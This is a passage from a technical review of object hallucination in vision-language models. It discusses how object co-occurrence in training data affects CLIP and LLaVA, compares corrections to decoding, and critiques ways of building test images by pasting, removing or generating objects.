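The second run also slows decoding. In one measurement in *NoLan*, ordinary decoding took 0.46 seconds per token (a word or part of one), compared with 0.75 for VCD and 0.63 for adaptive NoLan.

### Selecting captions instead of changing scores

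*HaloProbe* leaves the model's scores alone and estimates the probability that each object it names is real. One network looks at signals such as attention in individual heads and the model's confidence. It trains on data balanced so that position and repetition give nothing away. A second network estimates how likely an object is to be real from its position and repetition alone. If f and g are the two estimates, the combined probability is

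f × g / [f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)]

To choose a caption, the method generates five continuations of 20 tokens, keeps the one with the best score and repeats. For Qwen3-VL, this reduced CHAIRs from 25.8% to 15.6% and CHAIRi from 7.9% to 4.9%. The F1 score, which combines the share of named objects that are real with the share of real objects that are named, barely changed, from 74.9 to 75.2, so the captions probably named slightly fewer of the real objects. Because the method chooses among the model's own continuations, the model could already write better captions, as Nikolaus and colleagues had found when they re-ranked captions for withheld pairs. Generating five continuations takes several times as much computation as generating one.

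Another version uses GPT-5 to delete the suspect objects from a finished description. For LLaVA-1.5, this cut CHAIRs from 51.6% to 17.6%, but only to 37.4% without information about position and repetition. Much of this reduction therefore depends on where and how often an object appears in the description, not on better use of the image. Both networks were trained on COCO's object labels, so they may perform worse on other kinds of images.

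No one has reported testing these corrections on unseen combinations. The benchmarks contain ordinary photographs or general questions, and the researchers did not withhold any object pairs from training. When a visible object is part of an unseen combination, the image would favour the object's name even though the earlier words make it unlikely. Counting the visual evidence twice should help in that case, unless the cutoff has already excluded the name.

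## How pairings in pretraining data affect the vision encoder

Subtracting the language model's prior can only help if the vision encoder has encoded what is in the picture. But the encoder, like the language model, may have learned which objects usually appear together. If it encodes a rifle less clearly next to an object that rarely appears with rifles, the error is already in the language model's input.

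Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether CLIP's recognition of an object depends on which objects it was paired with in the pretraining data. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that CLIP recognised an object less often when the training captions rarely paired it with the object shown with it. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, by Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, found that CLIP handled sets of objects that had never appeared together almost as well as familiar sets. The studies share some models, including a ViT-B/32 version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, so the different results must come from the tests.

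### Why CLIP's scores should depend on pairings

To classify a picture with CLIP, a researcher writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a couch", and picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no further training. What the similarity measures depends on CLIP's loss, which for a batch of N image-text pairs is

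L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp s(xᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(xᵢ, tⱼ)] − (1/N) Σⱼ log [exp s(xⱼ, tⱼ) / Σᵢ exp s(xᵢ, tⱼ)]

where s(x, t) is the similarity of image x and caption t, divided by a constant. In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this loss is lowest when

s(x, t) = log [P(t | x) / P(t)] + constant

so the ideal similarity is itself a PMI, between a picture and a caption. Now suppose the picture shows a main object with pixels v and a second object a, and that the two are independent once we know the main object's class c. Bayes' rule then gives

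s(c) = log P(v | c) + PMI(a, c) + terms that are the same for every class

Even a perfectly trained CLIP should therefore combine the visual evidence for an object with how often that object appears alongside others in the picture. In the invented dataset, couches appear with dogs six times as often as chance predicts, and skateboards appear with dogs a fifth as often as chance predicts, so a dog in the picture favours "couch" over "skateboard" by 30 to 1.

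The visual evidence should outweigh the pairing when the picture is sharp, as with the dog on the skateboard. If accuracy on sharp pictures still depends on PMI, CLIP either gives the pairing too much weight or extracts too little from the pixels. How to interpret the result therefore depends on how clearly the test pictures show the object.

### Generated images of common and rare pairs

Qu and Xie counted words in LAION-400M's captions. They reduced each word to its dictionary form and kept the 21,718 words that appeared more than 10,000 times, which gives about 236 million possible pairs. Many of these pairs never occur, so Qu and Xie added small constants to the counts to keep every PMI finite.

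Their formula also divides by the number of words and word pairs instead of the number of captions. This lowers every PMI by about 19, assuming natural logarithms, but doesn't change the ranking. With the 19 added back, "breakfast" and "banana" (−17.9) appear together about three times as often as expected by chance, and "muffin" and "rifle" (−23.0) about a fiftieth as often as expected.

They then built a test set called GenPairs:

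1. Pair a class from ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, with a word that is not an ImageNet class. Some of the pairs never occur in LAION-400M.
2. Have a language model discard words that a picture cannot easily show, such as "success".
3. Have the same model write a one-sentence caption for each remaining pair, with both words as the focus of the image. One caption puts a blueberry muffin on the stock of a rifle.
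4. Generate an image from each caption with Flux.1-dev, a text-to-image model.

This produced images for 200,000 pairs. CLIP had to choose among ImageNet's classes, and an answer counted as correct if it named the class in the pair.

Accuracy rose almost linearly with PMI (r = 0.97). It was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. When Qu and Xie averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in a caption, the correlation rose to 0.99 and the gap to 18 points.

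The correlation of 0.97 must describe averages over groups of images, because each individual answer is either right or wrong. For single images, a 14-point accuracy gap between the extremes corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.1, so PMI is a poor predictor of whether CLIP will recognise the object in a particular picture. The effect is consistent but modest, and most errors have other causes.

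Larger encoders reduced the gap only slightly. Across four models trained on LAION-400M, it was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest. Because the training data stayed the same, this comparison shows little about the effect of more varied data.

### What else could lower accuracy on rare pairs

Image generators also learn from existing pictures, so Flux may draw a muffin on a rifle less well than a banana at breakfast. Qu and Xie list this as a limitation. They report that the images looked realistic even for rare pairs, but a realistic image can still have a distorted or half-hidden rifle. If the images have such flaws, part of the gap comes from Flux's difficulty with unusual pairs. To check this directly, researchers could have people confirm that each object is clearly visible, then measure the gap again on the images that pass.

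The second object can also draw CLIP towards the wrong class. CLIP labelled the picture of the rifle and muffin "Dutch oven". Since "muffin" was not among the possible answers, CLIP may have chosen the class closest to baked food. If so, the error doesn't show that the encoder failed to detect the rifle. An object that often appears with the right class is less likely to cause this problem because it tends to suggest that class, as breakfast does for a banana. Competition from one wrong class is probably not the full explanation, though, because accuracy also rose with caption PMI when the right class only had to be among CLIP's top five.

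How much the second object matters depends on its size. *CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) rendered scenes with one large object and three small ones, then checked which single-object picture had the vector most similar to the scene's. For a CLIP model trained on LAION data, that picture showed the large object 85% of the time. The preference was weaker in COCO photographs, at 39% for the largest object and 14% to 28% for each of the others. Position may matter too. In an example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), "dog" dropped out of the main concepts in CLIP's image vector when the dog moved from the centre of the picture to the edge.

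If Flux draws the unusual companion larger or nearer the centre, the layout will lower accuracy. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues avoided text-to-image generators for their own test because the generators often lack precise control over several objects, and because many use CLIP internally, which could carry CLIP's biases into the test.

Another problem is that the counts are of words rather than objects. Qu and Xie represented each ImageNet class by the last word of its name, so "pot pie" became "pie". One of their examples of a common pair is a pot pie with a chart, which has a PMI of −16.3, meaning it occurs about 16 times as often as chance predicts. This is probably because people write about pie charts, since few photographs show a chart beside a chicken pie. Such pairs make PMI a noisier measure of which objects appear together, and could make the true relationship look weaker.

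In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) found that many of CLIP's errors on animals in unusual surroundings came from viewpoint, scale or confusion between similar objects, although some tests count all such errors as caused by the background.

### Pasting a companion into a real photograph

Qu and Xie's second test avoids some of these problems. For ImageNet-Paste, they generated a picture of each companion on a white background, cut it out, shrank it to at most 10% of the original image's size, and pasted it at a random position in an ImageNet photograph. The main object comes from a real photograph, so it cannot be badly generated, and the companion's size and position do not depend on how rare the pair is.

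CLIP's accuracy still rose with PMI, though the correlation was weaker (r = 0.75), and the gap was 10 points. The smaller effect is not surprising, because a small cut-out should affect CLIP less than a second object that shares the focus of the image. This result is stronger evidence than the GenPairs result that accompanying objects change what CLIP recognises.

Qu and Xie describe the 10 points as a loss caused by the rare companion. However, the gap is between rare and common companions, so part of it may come from common companions raising accuracy. For instance, a cut-out of a saddle could help CLIP recognise a blurred horse. Comparing both kinds of edit with the original photograph would separate the two effects. The two tests may also measure partly different things, since fine-tuning CLIP on pasted images almost closed the gap on new pasted images but hardly changed the pattern on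 GenPairs.

Neither test shows which of CLIP's encoders learned the pairing. Training may have moved the text vector for "a photo of a banana" towards images of breakfast, or the image encoder may represent a banana less strongly when there is no breakfast around it. This matters for captioning because a VLM usually keeps the image encoder and discards the text encoder. It also receives a vector for every patch, whereas zero-shot classification uses one vector for the whole image, so an object that is weakly represented in the whole-image vector may still be clearly represented in the vectors for its own patches.

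### From CLIP to LLaVA

Qu and Xie tested whether the effect carries over to LLaVA-1.5-7B when it answers questions about photographs. They built one version with a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M and compared it with the public version, which uses OpenAI's CLIP. For each question, they averaged the PMI of all pairs of words from the question and its most common human answer. For example, the question "Who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman" gives the words "wear", "glasses" and "woman".

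| Test | Encoder | Correlation with PMI | Gap between top and bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | LAION CLIP | 0.70 | 15 points |
| TextVQA | OpenAI CLIP | 0.76 | 10 points |
| VQAv2, open questions | LAION CLIP | 0.62 | 15 points |
| VQAv2, open questions | OpenAI CLIP | 0.73 | 13 points |
| VQAv2, yes-or-no questions | LAION CLIP | 0.80 | 4 points |

Qu and Xie conclude that biases in the encoder reach the full model. The results fit that explanation, but they could also arise without the encoder playing any part. Words that appear together in LAION's captions presumably appear together in other text, so the language model has learned many of the same pairs. The PMI calculation also includes the answer. For example, if a question asks what colour a banana is, "yellow" has a high PMI with "banana", and the language model can guess it without the picture.

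Qu and Xie attribute the similarity between the two versions to similar pairings in the two encoders' training data, but both versions also use the same language model, which could also explain it. Larger encoders reduced the gap only slightly, from 15.8 points with the smallest to 14.0 with the largest on open VQAv2 questions, and from 16.1 to 15.3 on TextVQA. The shared language model makes this result hard to interpret too. Asking the questions without the images would show how much of the correlation comes from language alone.

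Qu and Xie also report that LLaVA tends to answer "yes" when the words in a question often appear together, whatever the image shows. They base this on questions whose correct answer was "yes", where the rate of "yes" answers rose with PMI (r = 0.77). But a model that recognises common pairs more easily would produce the same pattern without any bias. Separating the two explanations requires questions whose correct answer is "no", which Khayatan and colleagues used when they asked about absent objects with high PMI. Their results support the existence of the bias but do not trace it to the encoder.

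### Sets of objects that never appeared together

Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs from two standard retrieval tests, one with 5,000 COCO images and one with 1,000 Flickr images. CLIP ranks the images for a given caption and the captions for a given image. Their main measure was Recall@10, the share of cases in which a correct match is among the top ten.

They started with 945 nouns from the test captions and counted how often each object occurred in each CLIP model's training data. An object counted as present in a training example only if the caption named it and an automatic tagger found it in the image. They then kept the test cases whose objects had all occurred in the training data, but never all in the same example.

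Recall on these new sets was close to recall on known sets when CLIP searched for images, and slightly lower when it searched for captions. It rose steadily with the geometric mean of the single-object frequencies,

f_avg = [f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(oₙ)]^(1/n)

where f(o) is the number of training examples that contain object o. The reason for multiplying is that, if CLIP has to recognise each object separately, its chance of success should be the product of its chances on the individual objects. One very rare object then lowers the result for the entire set.

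The relationship held for CLIP models with different designs, trained on 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs, including one model trained only on synthetic images. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them, and that data collectors should balance how often each object appears.

The evidence for new pairs is weaker than this suggests, because a set of objects can be new even when every pair in it is familiar. Suppose five objects each appear independently in 1% of 400 million captions. Each of the ten pairs would then occur in about 40,000 captions, but the expected number of captions with all five is 0.04. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that their filter checks only whole sets and suggest looking at pairs next.

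Between 89% and 98% of the images in the caption search counted as new combinations. Most of them show ordinary scenes, but they count as new because an image contains many background objects and few captions list them all. Good recall on these "new" sets is therefore almost the same finding as good recall on COCO. The image search is a better test because it takes its objects from a caption and only 17% to 44% of its cases were new. Even there, as with robust-COCO, a training photograph could have shown all the objects without its caption naming them.

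Known and new sets of objects may also differ in size. A larger set is less likely to have occurred in full, and a caption that names more objects gives CLIP more detail to search with. This advantage for new sets could hide a penalty for unfamiliar combinations.

### Do the two studies disagree?

| | Qu and Xie, GenPairs | Wiedemer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name one of 1,000 classes | Rank the match in the top ten |
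| Images | Generated | Real photographs |
| What is rare or new | One pair of words | The whole set of objects |
| Familiar pairs in the hard cases | Main pair is rare or absent | Possibly all pairs are familiar |
| Main predictor | PMI of the pair | Frequencies of the single objects |
| Effect of unfamiliarity | 14-point gap | Little difference in recall |

The same encoder could produce both results because the tasks differ. Suppose, with invented scores, that CLIP normally gives "rifle" 25 points for a picture of a rifle but only 21 when there is a muffin on it, and gives "Dutch oven" 22 for the picture with the muffin. CLIP then chooses "Dutch oven", which counts as an error.

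CLIP can also be given the caption "a rifle with a muffin on it" and used to search a collection of photographs. If the scores for the objects are additive, the right picture gets 21 for the rifle and 20 for the muffin, a total of 41. A picture of a rifle alone gets 25 plus perhaps 5, and a picture of a muffin alone gets about 27. The right picture only needed to rank in the top ten, but it comes first by a wide margin, even though the encoder has the same weakness as before.

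The predictors are compatible too. In simplified form, both studies estimate part of the same equation:

log-odds of success = α + β × (average log frequency of the single objects) + γ × PMI

Wiedemer and colleagues find that β is positive, but they do not include PMI, so they cannot show that γ is zero. Qu and Xie find that γ is positive, using a measure that already divides by the single frequencies.

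This reconciliation is an inference, since neither group ran both tasks on the same pictures. A good test would use real photographs with exactly two clearly visible objects, cover a wide range of PMI, and include both predictors for classification and retrieval. If the inference is right, PMI should matter in both tasks but much less in retrieval, unless the collection contains many near matches.

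Wiedemer and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP learns objects separately also has a stricter form. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a model can generalise to unseen combinations only if the vectors for its concepts add together and are at right angles. In such a model, adding a muffin to an image would not change the score for "rifle". The gap on ImageNet-Paste suggests that CLIP does not fully meet this condition, though a search for the top ten can succeed even if the vectors overlap somewhat.

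### Unseen attributes

Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024) had already tested CLIP on a simpler case, pictures of one object with an unusual attribute. In *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, they combined 140 adjectives with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and generated pictures such as a red badger and a straw bathtub. People removed every picture that did not clearly show both the object and the attribute. The researchers then searched four large training collections and dropped any combination whose two words appeared in the same caption, even if the adjective described something else. They also removed images that closely resembled training images. About 21,000 combinations and 60,000 images remained.

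CLIP had to choose the right attribute-object combination from all 21,000. In one comparison, the best LAION-trained model was right 64.6% of the time, the best OpenAI model 52.3%, and two older models trained on much smaller collections 26.6% and 12.2%. Random guessing would succeed about once in 21,000 tries, so CLIP can combine a familiar attribute with a familiar object. More data did not always help, since a model trained on an unfiltered collection did worse than one trained on a filtered version with 7 billion fewer images.

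The test is easier than GenPairs in two ways. Each picture has only one main object, so CLIP can't label a different object instead. Every possible answer is also an unseen combination, so CLIP has to distinguish a red badger from other rare badgers but never has to choose it over a label it has often seen. A preference for familiar combinations would therefore barely lower the score. The OpenAI result is also less certain because the researchers could not search the private training data.

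They attribute CLIP's success to disentanglement, meaning that separate parts of a vector represent the object and the attribute. Models with more separate representations generally scored higher on the unseen combinations, but this is a correlation, and the models also differed in data and size. One of their measurements also complicates the explanation. To change an object's colour in CLIP's representation, they had to swap 40 dimensions in the best LAION model but only 5 in the best OpenAI model, although the LAION model was more accurate.

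### Later tests of pair frequency

*Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, the study of verb-noun pairs in first-person videos, comes closest to testing the combined equation. It predicts retrieval scores from how often the verb and the noun each occurred in pretraining, then adds how often they occurred together. In searches for a video from a description, the verb and noun frequencies alone explained 7% of the variation between pairs on one ranking measure, and adding the pair frequency raised this to 20%. On another measure, it rose from 2% to 9%. In searches for a description from a video, the gain was only 1 to 3 percentage points.

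Pair frequency therefore matters beyond the frequencies of the individual words, even in retrieval, though how much depends on the task. However, this evidence concerns verbs rather than objects, and here too some actions may be easier to recognise than others.

The researchers also compared each correct description with a version in which one word was changed. For "cut onion", they might replace the noun ("cut tomato") or the verb ("wash onion"). The model favoured the correct noun more strongly when the pair had occurred more often in pretraining, though the correlation was only 0.18. For verbs, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.07. Familiar pairs seem to help the model recognise the object more than the action.

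In another experiment, they adjusted a trained model's scores using only how common each description's words and their pairing were. This raised average precision on familiar pairs from 33.9 to 35.0 and lowered it on unseen pairs from 26.1 to 24.5. The overall score still improved because most of the test pairs were familiar. A model can therefore score higher on a retrieval benchmark by favouring common combinations, and the overall score won't show that it got worse on rare ones.

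*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, by Peng, Uselis and colleagues, reports a similar problem in tests of attributes. On synthetic images, the accuracy of nine CLIP models fell steadily as the combinations went from fully familiar to partly new to fully new. Wiedemer and colleagues' filter does not separate partly new combinations from fully new ones. Accuracy dropped similarly on two benchmarks with existing images, though the results were noisier.

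Peng and colleagues also examined ARO, a benchmark in which the model must choose between a correct caption and one with its attributes swapped. The correct captions matched combinations in COCO more often than the swapped ones (79.8% against 41.8%), so a model could often answer correctly by choosing the more familiar caption. Only 1.2% of the examples contained no combination found in COCO. An earlier benchmark, *CREPE* (2023), separated seen from unseen combinations for three large training datasets, but this is still uncommon.

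A new combination of objects can harm some abilities and spare others. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) tested small models on pictures of two objects, with some pairs withheld from training. When the researchers disabled parts of the model, it could no longer tell which object of an unseen pair was on the left (accuracy fell to about 50%), but it could still recognise both objects. Captioning relies on this recognition to avoid hallucinating or omitting objects, so poor results on tests of arrangement or attributes do not necessarily mean that the encoder has lost information about which objects are present.

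## Making test images of rare and unseen object combinations

It is hard to find enough photographs of rare combinations for a test. The invented dataset has only three pictures of a dog with a skateboard, which may also differ from other dog pictures in lighting, viewpoint or the size of the dog. Researchers therefore edit photographs or generate new ones, which also lets them make comparison pictures that differ in a single object. But the editing itself can cause errors. If a captioner misses a skateboard because it was badly pasted in, it might miss a badly pasted frisbee as well.

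A test that guards against this has five steps:

1. Count how often objects appear alone and together, and choose pairs that are rare even though each object is common.
2. Make pictures of each pair, along with comparison pictures made in the same way.
3. Have people check that both objects are visible, and apply the same standard to the comparison pictures.
4. Caption all the pictures with the same prompt and settings.
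5. Count hallucinations and omissions, and compare them with the rates for the comparison pictures and for captions written by people.

### Choosing the pairs

Both objects need to be common, partly because two rare objects may never appear together even if they are independent. If each appears in 50 of 10,000 images, we would expect them to share 0.25 images by chance, and they would share none 78% of the time. We would expect dogs and skateboards to share 15 images by chance, but they share only 3, and a count that low would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times. A model may also never have learned to recognise a rare object.

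A test that covers many objects also needs a score that can be compared between rare and common objects. *Stranger Things* divides PMI by −log P(a, b), which keeps the score between −1 and 1. In the invented dataset, this gives +0.41 for a dog with a couch and −0.20 for a dog with a skateboard.

It also helps if neither object looks like something that often appears with the other. If a captioner calls a skateboard beside a dog a "bench", the error may come from the similar shapes rather than from how often benches appear with dogs.

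### A dog, a skateboard and the comparison pictures

Suppose we have a photograph of a dog on a pavement and another of a person on a similar pavement. We cut a skateboard and a frisbee out of two other photographs, then paste each object into both pavement photographs at the same size and position. We use a frisbee because dogs often appear with frisbees, and because a frisbee can lie on the ground at about the same size as a skateboard.

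| Picture | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Dog, unedited | How often the captioner invents objects before any editing |
| Dog and skateboard | Performance on the rare combination |
| Dog and frisbee | How often the captioner misses a pasted object that is usual beside a dog |
| Person and skateboard | Whether it can name this skateboard in its usual company |
| Person and frisbee | How often it misses a pasted frisbee beside a person |

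We repeat this with a few hundred photographs and many different cut-outs, so that one odd-looking skateboard cannot decide the result. Say the captioner leaves out the pasted object at these invented rates:

| | Skateboard | Frisbee |
|---|---|---|
| Beside a dog | 40% | 15% |
| Beside a person | 20% | 10% |

The captioner misses the skateboard beside the dog 25 points more often than the frisbee. But it also misses skateboards 10 points more often than frisbees when they are beside a person, so skateboards are harder for it in general. The effect of the combination is what remains:

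(40 − 15) − (20 − 10) = 15 points

As with ImageNet-Paste, some of those 15 points may arise because the person, who usually appears with a skateboard, helps the model recognize it. Adding a picture of the skateboard on an empty pavement would show how many.

To measure hallucination, we count the objects each caption mentions that aren't in the image, especially objects that often appear with dogs or skateboards. For example, "A man and his dog with a skateboard" contains a hallucination if there is no man in the image. If captions mention a man in 2% of the unedited dog pictures and 12% after we add a skateboard, the skateboard probably caused most of the mistakes. The rate for pictures of a dog with a frisbee shows whether any pasted object would have a similar effect.

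### Pasting objects into photographs

*Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) introduces MetaIC, which automatically inserts objects into images. It uses metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for testing programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. MetaIC therefore needs no human caption for the original image or the edited one.

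It cuts objects out of Flickr photographs and pastes them into COCO photographs. The new object's area is usually 0.8 to 1.3 times a weighted average of the existing objects' areas. If an existing object fills 40% or more of the picture, the range drops to 0.1 to 0.37 times the average so that the new object doesn't crowd out the rest. The tester can also set how much of the existing objects the new one may cover, from 0 to 45%.

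MetaIC then compares the captions of the picture before and after the insertion. They have to satisfy

objects named after = objects named before ∪ {inserted object}

If the first caption is "A dog sitting on a sidewalk", the second must name a dog, a skateboard and no other object. A second rule checks singular and plural forms, so the caption must not call one pasted banana "bananas".

The relation compares the two captions with each other, not with the picture, so they pass if both mention a couch that isn't there. A person also has to review each failed check, because the captioner may have called the inserted bird a "parrot", a word missing from MetaIC's word list.

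Yu and colleagues made 1,000 random combinations of an object and a photograph, each at four levels of overlap, and used them to test five captioning models and a commercial service from Microsoft. They checked every pair of captions that MetaIC flagged and confirmed an error in 16,825 of them. Between 84.9% and 98.4% of the flagged pairs contained an error, depending on the system and the overlap. In one pair, a captioner described a bird inserted beside some elephants as "a person in a garment".

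Averaged over the six systems, about 70% of the insertions led to a confirmed error with no overlap and about 72% with the most overlap, so covering up the existing objects was not the main cause of the errors.

These figures don't measure the co-occurrence shortcut, because MetaIC chose its combinations at random and did not compare expected objects with unexpected ones. Some pasted objects also looked very odd, such as a horse standing on a roof and a spoon larger than a person. *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* (2023) notes that it is hard to keep a picture realistic when inserting an object. A captioner could fail on such pictures because of the pasted object's edges, position or size, as well as the objects around it.

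### Removing objects from photographs

To make more natural pictures, *ROME* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) removes objects instead, using an inpainting model to fill each gap so that it matches its surroundings. This is the more direct approach for most tests of hallucination, because the rest of the scene can still make a model likely to report the removed object.

After a removal, the captions should satisfy two conditions:

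objects named after ⊆ objects named before

objects named before but not after ⊆ removed objects

If the removed object was the only one of its kind in the image, the new caption must not mention that kind of object. For example, when the frisbee is removed from a photograph of a dog with a frisbee, "A dog on the grass" passes. "A dog catching a frisbee" fails because the frisbee is gone, and "A dog on a couch" fails because the first caption did not mention a couch.

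A photograph with n removable objects can produce 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ test pairs, each matching one version of the picture with another from which further objects have been removed. Eight objects give 6,305 pairs. ROME removed at most two objects from each of 226 photographs, and never the largest one, because the inpainting model did worse on large gaps. This produced 9,250 pairs.

Twenty-four people rated how natural the pictures looked, from 1 to 4. ROME's pictures averaged 3.33, close to the 3.56 for untouched COCO photographs. MetaIC's averaged 1.41 without overlap and 1.37 with it.

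How natural the pictures look seems to affect which captioners fail. The table shows how often each test led to a confirmed error, calculated from the two papers' counts.

| Captioner | MetaIC insertions, no overlap | ROME removals |
|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 94.8% | 25.1% |
| Microsoft's service | 85.8% | 18.1% |
| Oscar (base version) | 65.2% | 19.7% |
| VinVL (base version) | 56.3% | 18.1% |

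Microsoft's service did much worse than VinVL on the insertions but equally well on the removals. The columns are not directly comparable, because adding an object is a different task from removing one and the same wrong caption can appear in several ROME pairs. Yu and colleagues found that both Microsoft's service and Show, Attend and Tell often ignored objects that looked out of place. A test that used only pasted objects would have overstated how much worse these two captioners are on realistic pictures.

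ROME is a flawed test of expectations because it removed objects regardless of whether the scene made them likely, and its error categories do not include hallucination. Misclassified objects made up 41% of the errors, omissions 34%, wrong quantities 23% and wrong actions 2%. Some of the omissions may arise because removing one object makes another more prominent. If the captioner mentions a bench only after the frisbee is removed, the new caption is correct but violates the relation the test expects between the two captions. The researchers then confirm an omission in the original caption.

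Inpainting can also leave traces of the removed object or damage other parts of the image. A shadow or part of a frisbee's rim might be enough for a captioner to write "frisbee" without relying on the scene. Poor inpainting accounted for 19% of the 1,121 pairs that ROME flagged wrongly, as when it made a basket in someone's hand hard to recognise.

As a control, we could use the same method to remove an object that rarely appears with the others in the picture. For example, we could remove the skateboard from pictures of a dog and a skateboard, then measure how often captions still mention it. If the skateboard and frisbee are similar in size, and so are the gaps they leave, traces of the editing should cause about as many false mentions of one as of the other. Any additional mentions of the missing frisbee are better evidence that the captioner infers it from the rest of the scene.

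### Searching for pictures that contradict a model's expectations

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoHallusion*, automated the choice of object as well as the editing. Their system starts with a scene from COCO or an image generator and asks the VLM under test, using text alone, which objects it expects there. It then edits the scene in one of three ways:

- It inserts the object that fits the rest of the scene least, such as a cooking pot in an office.
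- It inserts one of two objects that usually go together, such as a coffee maker, and asks about the missing one, such as coffee beans.
- It removes the object that the rest of the scene makes most likely.

For the first strategy, let C be the objects in the scene. For each candidate q, the system measures the distance d between the truth about q and what the language model would say given only an object c from the scene. It chooses the object with the largest total:

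q* = the q that maximises the sum over c in C of d(answer from c alone, truth about q)

The cooking pot has the largest total because every desk, monitor and office chair makes a pot seem unlikely, although the edited picture will contain one. To choose an object to remove, the system picks the one with the smallest total.

The VLM then answers questions about whether objects are present and where they are. Some questions include a caption or another description that the same VLM wrote. Wu and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in 97.7% of cases with generated scenes and 98.7% with real photographs. An attack succeeds if any answer is wrong or if two answers contradict each other, so these rates are not the share of questions that the models got wrong. It took about 2.5 questions on average to produce a hallucination.

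In a comparison with GPT-4V Turbo, the overall success rate depended little on the model's expectations. Wu and colleagues used the same method to paste three kinds of object into images, with 200 cases of each. The table gives the percentage of cases with at least one error of each type.

| Error | Object chosen to clash | Random object | Object that fits the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong or inconsistent answer | 96.0% | 98.5% | 93.0% |
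| Wrong about whether an object is present | 62.0% | 50.5% | 27.5% |
| Wrong about its position | 71.2% | 74.9% | 70.9% |

The attack succeeded 93% of the time even when the object belonged in the scene, so the high overall rate is not evidence of a co-occurrence shortcut. The second row is much better evidence, because the model was wrong about whether an object was present more than twice as often when the object clashed with the scene as when it fit. Pasting alone cannot explain that gap, since all three kinds of object were pasted in the same way.

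The gap still partly reflects help from context, though, because a model may mention a keyboard on the desk without recognising the pasted one.

Size had about as large an effect as fit. The pasted objects were normally 200 pixels wide and high in pictures of 1,024 by 1,024, or about 4% of the area. With clashing objects, errors about presence fell from 78.5% at 100 pixels to 43.5% at 400, a 35-point difference that is practically the same as the gap between clashing and fitting objects. A test with small skateboards and large frisbees could therefore find a strong "co-occurrence effect" in a model that had no such bias. Matching the width and height of the whole cut-out isn't quite enough to prevent this, since a long, thin skateboard fills less of a square than a frisbee does.

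Letting each model choose its own difficult objects helps reveal that model's weaknesses, but it makes models harder to compare, so ranking them requires a common set of images. When Wu and colleagues gave every model the same images, with objects that GPT-4V Turbo had chosen, LLaVA-1.5's error rate on object presence fell from 87.4% to 70.5% and MiniGPT-4's fell from 89.8% to 61.8%, while Claude 3's hardly changed.

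All these models are now several generations old, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the pasted objects had visible signs of editing. Their test also asks questions instead of requesting captions, so, like POPE, it can elicit a hallucination that the model would never have written unprompted. The same edited pictures would work for testing captions with the five-step procedure above.

### Generating the whole picture from text

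An image generator can draw a dog and a skateboard together, with matching light and shadows and no visible edges from pasting. Qu and Xie made the GenPairs pictures this way, but generators may themselves default to familiar combinations.

Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, measured this tendency in text-to-video models. They wrote 400 prompts for scenes that are unusual but possible to depict, such as a snowy beach or a surfboard standing in a grassy field. They used GPT-4o, a VLM, to compare frames from each video with the prompt and with a more common version of the scene. By this measure, Mochi's videos reverted to the common version for 47% of the prompts, HunyuanVideo's for 38% and CogVideoX's for 52%. For the 50 prompts that put an object in an unusual place, Mochi's rate was 42%.

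Their correction, also called DCR, works while the model is generating. These models start with random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, the usual method makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

Δ = w × (prediction with the prompt − prediction without it)

DCR adds a third prediction, from a prompt for the common scene. For "a snowy beach", that prompt might be "a tropical beach". It then calculates the direction from the requested scene to the common one:

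a = w′ × (prediction for the common scene − prediction without a prompt) − Δ

If Δ points partly along a, DCR removes some or all of that part:

Δ_new = Δ − λa, where λ = α × max(a · Δ, 0) / |a|²

The weight α is zero in the early steps, which set the layout, and rises later. Mochi's rate of reverting to the common scene fell from 47% to 31% overall, and from 42% to 28% for objects in unusual places. Simply telling the generator to avoid the common scene lowered the overall rate only to 44% and made some videos almost black.

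The exact rates are uncertain because no people checked GPT-4o's judgements, and a VLM may itself be inclined to see the common scene. The benchmark also includes unusual sizes, materials and times of day, and video generators may differ from image generators. But other work finds related problems in still images:

- *DOS* (2025) links failures to draw several objects together with pairs that rarely share a caption in the training data.
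- *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that generators asked for a mouse chasing a cat tend to draw the cat chasing the mouse.
- *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that two methods for unusual prompts could add the beard to "a bearded apple" but badly distorted the apple.

Generated images that omit or distort objects would bias a captioning test. Suppose a generator leaves out the skateboard in 20% of images meant to show a dog with a skateboard, but in only 5% of those meant to show a person with one. A captioner that described every image perfectly would seem to omit the skateboard 15 percentage points more often for dogs. Distorted skateboards could have the same effect.

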